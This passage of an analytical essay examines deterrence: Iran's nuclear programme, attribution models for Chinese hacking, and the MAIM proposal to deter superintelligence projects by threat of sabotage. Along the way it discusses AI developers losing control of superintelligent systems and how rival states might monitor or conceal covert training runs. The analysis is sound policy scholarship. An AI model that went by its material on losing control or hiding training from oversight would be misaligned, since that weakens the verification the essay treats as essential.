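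The attacks did great damage. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in the autumn of 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. But outsiders now know much less about the programme than before. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes how inspectors went from almost daily visits to none at the bombed sites, and can no longer verify where the 440 kilograms are. One enrichment plant has never been inspected. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*, reports that even the plant's exact location remains unconfirmed.

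Iran says it will not readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and the United States has met its conditions. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and IAEA findings did precede both campaigns. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that it knows little about it. A state that expects its opponents to bomb whatever inspectors find has good reason to keep inspectors out. States would have the same reason to refuse inspections of their AI data centres if other governments threatened to sabotage those centres.

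### Attacking on suspicion

A threat may fail to stop a state from arming in secret. The possibility of secret arming can also lead to attacks on states that are not arming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows this with a formal model. In the model, if others would see a state arming, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If the state could arm unnoticed, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before anyone can stop it. Its opponent knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

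A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose a finished weapon adds 10 to the target's payoff and subtracts 10 from the defender's. The programme subtracts 2 from the target's payoff. An attack destroys any programme that exists, and subtracts 4 from the defender's payoff and a further 6 from the target's. The outcomes are as follows.

| | Defender attacks | Defender does not attack |
|---|---|---|
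| **Target arms** | target −8, defender −4 | target +8, defender −10 |
| **Target does not arm** | target −6, defender −4 | target 0, defender 0 |

If the defender can see everything, it will attack a target that arms, because it loses 4 by attacking and 10 by letting the target arm. The target knows this and would end up with −8 by arming and 0 by holding back, so it holds back and there is no war.

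Suppose that the defender has only a 30 percent chance of finding proof of a programme, and attacks only if it finds that proof. The target's expected payoff from arming is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.2, which is more than the 0 it gets from not arming, so it arms. In this example, the chance of detection would have to reach 50 percent for the threat to deter.

The defender can do the same calculation, so finding no proof does not reassure it. It loses 4 if it attacks and 10 if it waits while the target is secretly arming, so it will attack on suspicion once it thinks the chance of secret arming is above 40 percent. But if it always attacked, the target would have no reason to spend 2 on a programme that was sure to be destroyed, and the defender would then have no reason to attack.

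Neither side can settle on one course, so each has to act unpredictably. With these numbers, in equilibrium the target arms about half the time, and the defender attacks about 62 percent of the time when it has found nothing. The target is arming in exactly 40 percent of the cases where the defender has found nothing, so six in ten attacks made without proof hit a state that was not arming.

This problem gets worse when the defender loses less by attacking. If it loses only 2, it will act on a suspicion of 20 percent, and eight in ten of the attacks it makes without proof will hit an innocent state. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude, in general terms, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be waged against states that are not arming. An easy, low-risk way to stop a rival's project would make the defender's threats more credible, but it would also give the rival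 less assurance that restraint would keep it safe.

The model leaves out the options real governments have to negotiate, invite inspectors or spend more on intelligence, and real governments do not choose their policies at random. It also assumes that an attack ends the programme, but Iraq began a bigger one after the attack on Osirak. If attacks only delay a programme, the defender gains less from them and should be slower to strike.

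Debs and Monteiro illustrate their argument with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The United States went to war largely over weapons programmes that Saddam had already dismantled. He could have reduced the suspicion by giving inspectors full access, but after his capture he told American interrogators that he had worried more about Iran discovering how weak Iraq had become.

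## The 2015 American sanctions threat over Chinese commercial hacking

In the 2010s the United States was trying to stop hackers linked to the Chinese state from copying American companies' trade secrets for the benefit of Chinese competitors. This is the closest precedent for the theft of model weights. The hacking was harder to see than a secret nuclear programme, which needs a site that an opponent can find and bomb. The victims still had their files, and Beijing denied any part in the theft.

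### An order without names

The United States began by charging individuals. In May 2014, a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese army. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* alleges, for example, that in 2010 one officer stole pipe designs for four nuclear plants that the American company Westinghouse was building in China. These were the first American charges against a state's personnel for this kind of hacking. Tandon (2014), in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*, reports that Beijing summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. China was never likely to hand the officers over for trial.

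On 1 April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an executive order, *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015). It allowed the Treasury to freeze the American assets of foreigners who stole trade secrets by hacking, and barred them from entering the country. It named no country, company or person. The Treasury would choose the targets later and give them no notice, so they could not move their money first. The order also covered anyone who knowingly used secrets that someone else had stolen. A White House fact sheet, *Executive Order Blocking the Property of Certain Persons* (2015), gives the example of a corporation that profits from such secrets. Covering these users made the threat more serious, because an army hacker in Shanghai may own nothing in America, but a large Chinese exporter has customers and bank accounts there.

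Unlike most declaratory deterrence, the order specified the penalty but not who would face it or how much theft would trigger it. The threat was partly compellence, because it sought to stop theft that was already under way.

At the end of August, the Washington Post reported that officials were preparing "unprecedented" sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals and might decide within two weeks (Fortune, 2015). Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September for his first state visit. In *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, Jack Goldsmith (2015), a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, scornfully listed years of similar reports after which little had happened. He argued that the public indecision was itself harmful because other governments and criminals could see it too.

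Beijing seems to have taken the threat more seriously. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the head of China's domestic security commission, to Washington, where the two sides talked through the night. The administration then put the sanctions on hold to avoid spoiling Xi's state visit, but kept them as a possibility, as Hackett (2015) reports in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all*. Obama kept up the pressure in public, calling the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" on 16 September, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

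On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said the question now was whether words would be "followed by actions," and that he could still use sanctions "either retrospectively or prospectively." Punishing old thefts after China had stopped would have undermined the assurance that it could avoid sanctions by stopping, but Obama did not do this.

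### Did the theft stop?

The best public evidence comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, studied 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests and identified 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them into American networks. The number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers quoted in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

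But the decline in break-ins began in mid-2014, before the executive order and more than a year before the pledge, so neither can have started it. The indictments came at about the time it began, as did several changes inside China. Xi was bringing the army's scattered hacking units under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to use state resources for their own purposes. Both could have reduced the number of break-ins without American pressure, although the biggest military reorganisation came only at the end of 2015, too late to explain the start of the decline.

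Part of the fall may be an illusion. FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw, and exposure had already led at least one group to replace a well-known tool with others harder to detect. If many groups did the same, the count would have dropped even if the theft had continued.

If American pressure was the main cause of the decline, break-ins should have fallen more in the United States than elsewhere. FireEye reports a decline across the United States and 25 other countries combined, which suggests a cause inside China. One group does fit the American explanation, because it stopped attacking organisations in the United States but kept breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. But another used the same tools against American, German and Japanese chemical companies throughout, and 13 groups were still breaking into American, European and Japanese companies after the pledge. FireEye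 attributes the decline to a combination of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure. The sanctions threat probably helped to produce the pledge, but the timing suggests that the indictments are more likely to have reduced the hacking.

Whatever restraint there was did not last, and by 2026 Washington was also issuing warnings about the copying of AI models. In November 2018 the US trade representative's office said that China had not fundamentally changed its practices (USTR 2018). It found that theft by hacking had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since March of that year, as quoted in FreightWaves' *USTR*. Tax Notes summarises the report as describing a five-year rise that became noticeably steeper from 2017. FireEye's figures contradict the claim of a five-year rise, and the office had a motive to stress the theft, because the administration had just put tariffs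 on about $200 billion of Chinese goods. The tariffs may also have weakened China's reasons for restraint, since they punished it for many other practices too. But the reported steeper rise began in 2017, before those tariffs, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

### Knowing and proving

A government attributes an attack privately when it has enough evidence to satisfy itself, and publicly when it names the culprit and gives others a reason to agree. Private attribution is enough for a secret reprisal, but indictments and sanctions require a public accusation. A government that publishes its evidence can lose its sources, because a hacker who learns how investigators found him will change his methods.

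FireEye says that it never finds a "smoking gun." It accumulates clues such as the language settings in malicious software, the hackers' working hours and the servers they use. Hackers can fake any of these, but even careful ones make mistakes.

In 2013 Mandiant, a private company later part of FireEye, made the public case easier by publishing a report that traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398. The head of the Senate intelligence committee called the report's findings "essentially correct," endorsing the accusation without revealing any American intelligence. The indictment a year later went further by "exposing the faces and names behind the keyboards," in the words of a Justice Department official quoted in a story carried by PBS. The executive order required less proof than a trial, since the Treasury only had to determine that someone was responsible.

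Naming a hacker does not prove that a government sent him. The pledge forbade only theft that a government carried out or "knowingly" supported, and Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. FireEye's 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and FireEye often could not tell how far the state directed them. The purpose of a theft can be unclear too. The pledge allowed spying for national security, and some groups stole navigation technology that armies and companies could both use. A thief of model weights could likewise claim to be spying for national security.

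### One clue, several suspects

Doubtful attribution lowers the penalty an attacker expects. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) show in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that with several possible attackers, doubt about one also affects how the others behave.

In their model, at most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack. If it attacks, it gains an amount x, which only it knows, and it loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender does not see who attacked, only a signal, which may show nothing unusual. The signal can mislead the defender in three ways: a false alarm, when there was no attack; a detection failure, when an attack leaves no sign; and misidentification, when the evidence points to the wrong attacker.

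Retaliating is worth y to the defender if the target is guilty, and y − 1, which is a loss, if the target is innocent. If the defender thinks an attacker is guilty with probability β, it retaliates when

β > 1 − y

An attacker has to consider that the defender might punish it even if it does nothing. What matters is how much attacking raises its chance of punishment, so it attacks when

x > Σ (p − q) × r

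The sum runs over all the signals the defender might see. For each signal, p is its probability if this attacker attacks, q is its probability if nobody attacks, and r is the probability that the defender retaliates against this attacker after seeing it.

The belief β depends on how often each attacker attacks as well as on the technical evidence. If Russia starts hacking more, any given break-in is more likely to be Russian. China then draws less suspicion and retaliation, so it has more reason to hack. Attackers can exploit this. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics, when North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony.

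One of the paper's examples has two attackers, here called A and B. A third of the time A has an opportunity, a third of the time B does, and otherwise nobody does. A gains 1 from four-fifths of its opportunities and 0.5 from the rest. B gains 1 from half of its opportunities and 0.25 from the rest. For the defender y is 0.25, so it must be more than 75 percent sure before it retaliates. There are no false alarms, and real attacks leave these clues:

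| | No clue | Clue 1 | Clue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **B attacks** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose A attacks at four-fifths of its opportunities and B at half. Clue 1 comes from A with a weight of 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53 and from B with a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.17, so A is guilty with 76 percent probability and the defender retaliates against A. Clue 2 can come only from B, so the defender retaliates against B. A's attacks carry a two-in-three risk of punishment, which deters A when it would gain 0.5 but not 1. B's attacks carry a one-in-three risk, which deters B when it would gain 0.25 but not 1. Both therefore attack as often as supposed, so the situation is stable.

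Suppose B becomes more aggressive and gains 1 from every opportunity, so that it always attacks. B's weight behind clue 1 doubles to 0.33, and the probability that A is guilty drops to 62 percent, so the defender no longer retaliates after clue 1. A can then attack at every opportunity, although nothing about A has changed. Even if A does so, the probability that it is guilty given clue 1 is only 67 percent, which is still too low for the defender to retaliate.

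### When better evidence backfires

In the original example, the defender misses a third of A's attacks. Suppose it buys sensors that catch all of them, but the newly caught attacks leave clue 2 and look like B's work. At the old attack rates, clue 2 would come from A 62 percent of the time and from B 38 percent, so the defender could not punish either. B would then attack at every opportunity. Clue 1 would become weaker evidence against A, so A would do the same. The overall chance of an attack would rise from 43 to 67 percent because the defender would be better at noticing attacks but no better at telling who made them. An AI company with better alarms on its weights but no way to trace intruders might have the same problem.

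Seeking too much certainty can also backfire, even with a single attacker. Suppose a clue appears after three-quarters of attacks and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. The attacker would gain 1/3 from an attack, and the defender retaliates if it is more than 50 percent sure that it was attacked. If the defender always retaliated after a clue, the attacker would never attack. Every clue would then be a false alarm, and the defender would stop retaliating. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks just often enough to leave the defender exactly 50 percent sure after a clue, so its attack rate *a* satisfies *a* × 3/4 = (1 − *a*) × 1/4, which gives *a* = 1/4.

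The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that proves guilt but appears in only a quarter of attacks. Now only half of attacks produce the ordinary clue without the code, so that clue alone is weaker evidence than before. The condition becomes *a* × 1/2 = (1 − *a*) × 1/4, and the attack rate rises to 1/3. Even if punishment is certain whenever the code appears, the attack rate still rises, because a one-in-four risk of punishment does not outweigh the gain from attacking.

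Other improvements always help, such as reducing false alarms, catching more of the attacks that the defender can trace to the right culprit, or catching more attacks in general without becoming worse at identifying who made them. Baliga and colleagues find that it is better to miss an attack than to detect it with too little evidence to punish the attacker. The attack goes unpunished either way, but detecting it casts doubt on similar evidence against others. In 1998 American investigators at first blamed Iraq for break-ins to military networks that turned out to be the work of three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

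In the model, adding a harsher penalty to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit may choose the mild penalty where it would otherwise have used the harsh one. A threat that is vague about the response can therefore weaken deterrence by leaving mild penalties available.

### Committing in advance

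Once an attack has happened, retaliation cannot prevent it, so the defender weighs only what it would gain by punishing the culprit against the risk of punishing someone innocent. If it could commit to a retaliation policy beforehand, it would also consider the attacks that the policy would deter. Baliga and colleagues prove that such commitment never makes any attacker attack more and can make attackers attack less. Commitment does not require the defender to retaliate after every signal.

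Another of their examples shows why. It has one attacker, whose gain is sometimes 1/4 and sometimes 1. A weak clue appears a third of the time, whether or not there has been an attack. A strong clue appears after half of attacks, and a sixth of the time when there has been no attack. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either clue. Attacking raises the chance of punishment by only (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2 = 1/6, so the attacker takes every opportunity. Retaliation after the weak clue doesn't deter the attacker, who would suffer it just as often without attacking.

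A defender that can commit ignores the weak clue and retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong one. An attack then raises the chance of punishment by 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, which is just enough to deter the attacker when its gain is small, so it attacks at half of its opportunities instead of all of them.

This counts against Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. An attack from a server in China is weak evidence of Chinese involvement, because hackers elsewhere can take over the server. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three researchers, recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is not. A public declaration could follow this advice by stating how sure the government must be before it responds, while leaving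 the response open. Obama came close in 2015 when he said that sanctions were for cases "where we have proof," but he did not commit to using them even then.

The model assumes that the defender will want to retaliate once it is sure of the culprit, but there was reason to doubt that in 2015. Goldsmith thought American companies had so much to lose from Chinese retaliation that Washington could not respond effectively, and better evidence about who was stealing their files would not have changed that.

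## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threat of sabotage

The sanctions that Obama threatened in 2015 would have punished theft after it happened. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a threat that governments would carry out before the harm occurred. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They argued that a state close to building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and they called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

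### Why rivals would attack

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and answer its critics. They argue that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons very quickly and might even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back. The most likely route to such an advantage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an unbridgeable one. The developer might also lose control of the result, which would endanger everyone, including its allies.

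Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop such a project, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they would be able to. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and the best chips come through fragile supply chains.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, describes the threatened responses as an escalation ladder in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The ladder begins with covert sabotage, continues with open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and ends in wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

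TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article that presented the paper to the public, states the declaratory part of the proposal most plainly. It urges the United States to make clear that any rival's "destabilizing AI project" will provoke retaliation. Such a warning leaves both the red line and the response vague. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to go further by signalling which situations would bring more severe sabotage and by discussing with their rivals where the red lines are.

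The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without suffering nuclear retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to show why that logic fails in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive tasks. Suppose a nuclear first strike disarms the victim with probability π. Success brings the attacker a gain V, failure brings destruction D, and the attempt has a fixed cost I. Striking first pays only if

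V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With D at 100, I at 1 and an even chance of success, victory must be worth more than 102. If the victim protects its weapons so well that the chance of success falls to one in ten, victory must be worth more than 910. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate, so fear of retaliation does not restrain the leader. If the winner fails to control its AI, the loser suffers the disaster too.

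MAIM deals with this by having states attack earlier, before anyone has won. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that this reverses Cold War logic, because nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge a preemption scheme by the standards of retaliation, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt but not reassuring, since the attacks on Iran also caused inspectors to lose access.

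### A prediction and a recommendation

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper left unclear whether it was predicting MAIM or recommending it. According to Delaney in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, it does both. It predicts that great powers will threaten each other's superintelligence projects without being told to. It recommends that they keep those projects visible and vulnerable to each other, even when technology makes hiding them easier, because an unrestrained race would be worse. Someone could accept the prediction and still want the United States to resist by protecting its data centres and promising severe retaliation for any sabotage.

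There is little evidence for the prediction so far. MIRI asked in 2025 why governments were not already making such threats. Mazarr (2026) finds that neither side seems to think in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

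The idea has received attention in Washington. In an August 2026 study published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, discussed what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that his options included cyberattacks and, as the most dangerous last resort, bombing. But Stokes also argues in the study that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to put it to valuable uses at a reasonable cost and would not always succeed. Leaders who agreed with him would have less reason to risk a war over a rival's lead, and their threats to do so would be less credible.

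Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but if a threat were made before attitudes changed, its audience would still regard training AI as legitimate business and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous.

### What a rival can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can follow each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, none of which outsiders can see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed for considerably less money than American frontier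 models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

Progress may also come in bursts that outpace intelligence work, and development is spread across many companies and sites. At least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone are developing frontier models. Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate, and a government could release false information to make its programme look less advanced than it is.

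A state could misjudge a rival's AI work in either direction. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake the effort for a superintelligence project. It might also miss a new model design that put China far ahead. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack on suspicion and so has a reason to attack first. The same danger arises in Debs and Monteiro's model of secret arming.

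Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Governments would spy on each other's AI projects and worry about them even without MAIM, but a declared threat of sabotage gives a rival a new reason to hide work it might otherwise have done in the open.

The original paper's remedy is transparency, and it suggests that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat needs a red line that the state can monitor, and the state cannot monitor it until the inspections begin. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten things it can already find, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI. MIRI calls this blackmail and expects states to resist it.

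### Where to draw the line

MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence. They include a credible and sufficiently severe threat and a target that responds to incentives. They also require a red line that an actor must cross to do the forbidden thing, and that the defender can monitor and communicate clearly. MIRI thinks MAIM's main weakness is that it lacks such a line.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a threshold. They define it as fully autonomous AI research, rather than research in which AI assists people. But a company can move gradually from assisted to autonomous research by letting AI write the code, then run the experiments, then choose them. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. No single step looks worth a war, and a developer can exploit this by advancing in small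 steps, a tactic known as salami slicing. For example, a project that adds 10 percent to its computing power every month will more than triple it within a year, without any month standing out.

MIRI considers drawing the line earlier, at models capable of autonomous research. But a model that is better at programming in general will probably be better at AI research too, so the line would forbid much ordinary progress. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve it after training by refining it or giving it new tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, and it would have little time to respond. Arnold cites the possibility of a leap to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years, which would leave time to disrupt it.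 Even a few months may be too short, however.

Their second answer is that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Law also relies on vague terms such as "reasonable." Delaney adds that no rule specifies exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew its incursions would go unpunished.

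These examples support being vague about how much of an act a defender will tolerate when everyone can recognise the act. A defender will usually notice a blackout or a foreign aircraft in its airspace, but a rival's progress towards superintelligence may include no such definite event. The grid example also proves little by itself, since other governments may not have wanted to attack the grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold like "AGI" would mean too little to shape a rival's expectations. They would start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through talks or, if talks failed, through mild sabotage that shows a rival it has gone too far.

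### Sabotage that only delays

Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised a different difficulty. If the penalty for building superintelligence is losing the project, a state that gives up the project in advance loses almost as much, so the threat gives it little reason not to try.

Suppose a project costs 2 and superintelligence would be worth 10 to the state that builds it. If sabotage stops the project with probability *s*, the expected value of trying is 10 × (1 − *s*) − 2, so the threat deters only if *s* is above 80 percent. If superintelligence is worth 100, *s* must be above 98 percent. The more decisive superintelligence would be, the more reliable the sabotage has to be, and MAIM rests on the premise that superintelligence would be extremely decisive.

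MIRI doubts that sabotage could be nearly that reliable. Developers who noticed interference with a training run could return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never halted it. Players in an exercise do not face real losses, and MIRI admits that the sample is small. It also acknowledges that real leaders might be more cautious than the arithmetic implies, and might refuse to risk a huge investment on a project that would probably fail.

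Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to go ahead with its project. The threat would push the state towards less dangerous methods, and protecting the project would use up money it could have spent on research. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These are real benefits, but they come from obstructing a state that deterrence has failed to stop.

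### The risk of war

A state could make sabotage more reliable by attacking harder, but doing so would also put it in more danger. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China would have to weigh this before sabotaging an American project, and might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side watches the other for signs that are easy to misread.

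The escalation ladder is meant to reduce this danger. A government would begin with mild measures, giving its rival time to negotiate. Stokes, too, thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But the mildest measures are the least likely to stop a project, and each step up the ladder would be a less credible threat. Delaney thinks gradual escalation could convince a doubtful rival that the threat is serious. It would also make later attacks less of a surprise, since a state that has suffered one small attack will prepare for a larger one.

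### Hidden and protected projects

Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to build underground, spread its training over many sites or conceal its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that large data centres are hard to bury, and that protecting them would take so much time and effort that the developer would fall behind its competitors. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data centre. This would be a much clearer red line than a recursion, but a state would cross it long before anyone knew what the building was for.

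MAIM also conflicts with efforts to stop the theft of model weights, because it requires projects to stay vulnerable. One option Delaney lists for those who favour MAIM is to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and disrupt it without using missiles. The same weaknesses would make the weights easier to steal. The defender of MAIM describes stealing weights as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A government that adopted this view could hardly also threaten to punish the theft of weights.

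### One chance in four

Delaney has put numbers on the prediction, taking the United States as the leader and China as the country making threats. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give

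0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The result is a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. The inputs are one researcher's judgements. Adding ten percentage points to each raises the result to 39 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15 percent. The inputs also affect one another, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

The 25 percent figure is of little use for judging whether a threat alone would deter, because Delaney counts the second step as met only if attacks cause the delay. He does consider the possibility that a government would give way before being attacked. If the United States expected China to attack and expected to back down afterward, he writes, its best course might be not to race, or at least not "visibly." In his view, whether a standoff could survive a secret attempt to build superintelligence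 would depend on how well each side could verify what the other was doing.

### Restraint and resilience

Some researchers would rather reduce the fear that leads to threats. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja assume no such promise would be believable, and Patell and Guest agree that it would be hard to make one credible.

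A US promise not to overpower China may fail because superintelligence would shift the balance of power. Suppose the United States would lose reputation worth 5 units by breaking the promise. It would keep the promise if it could gain only 3 units by overpowering China, but not if superintelligence raised the gain to 50. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it was strong enough and then break it. Leaders and their aims also change, so a sincere promise today is weak evidence of how a later government will act.

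Patell and Guest suggest public commitments, rules written into AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and measures that would make it difficult or impossible for a government to attack even if it wanted to. They admit that these steps would probably not reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance and hostility. But real governments are less certain than that. China may doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance, or may expect to catch up, and modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent a war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also prefer cooperation to racing, and allow only that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might help.

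RAND researchers have proposed making a rival's lead less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it. Mazarr would combine resilience with formal commitments by the United States and its rival not to attack each other's AI projects.

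Both approaches could make a covert training run less attractive. A government has less reason to risk a secret project if it does not fear domination, or if the project would not let it dominate others. But Mazarr's version of resilience includes concealing, dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat these steps as signs of a bid for dominance, and the same steps would make a covert run harder to find.

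### A threat against a covert run

Declared threats are better aimed at covert training runs than at superintelligence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that a government will struggle to deter others from developing a future AI that it cannot define or recognise. She sees more promise in threats to what AI development depends on, such as energy, chips and data centres. MIRI would also draw the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

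A government could therefore announce that it will respond to any undeclared training run above a certain size, without saying how. The red line would then be clear and the response vague, whereas the article in TIME is vague about both. The line would come well before a recursion, leaving more time to act. It would still be hard to enforce against a run hidden inside an ordinary data centre, which is why proposals to limit training cover verification at such length.

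A threat limited to undeclared training runs could also assure developers that declared runs would be left alone, which MAIM does not do. If the United States claims a right to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, China and Russia can claim the same right against American companies, and the article in TIME predicts that they will. Because MAIM threatens open projects as well as secret ones, a developer gains no safety by declaring its work and may show its rivals where to strike. The narrower threat would give developers a reason to declare their runs, provided they believed the government's assurance.

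## DeepSeek's reported training on banned chips

A government that threatened to respond to undeclared training runs would first have to find them, probably without the host country's help. The fullest public example of what it might learn concerns DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. In 2026, an American official accused the company of training its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips. The United States does not allow exports of Blackwells to China.

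DeepSeek did not hide the run itself. The industry was expecting the new model, V4, and DeepSeek published its weights in April 2026. No rule forbade the training, and the alleged offence was a breach of export controls, so DeepSeek had reason to hide only the hardware. This was a fairly favourable test of outside detection, because learning something about an expected run is easier than discovering an unexpected one.

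### Six sources and an official

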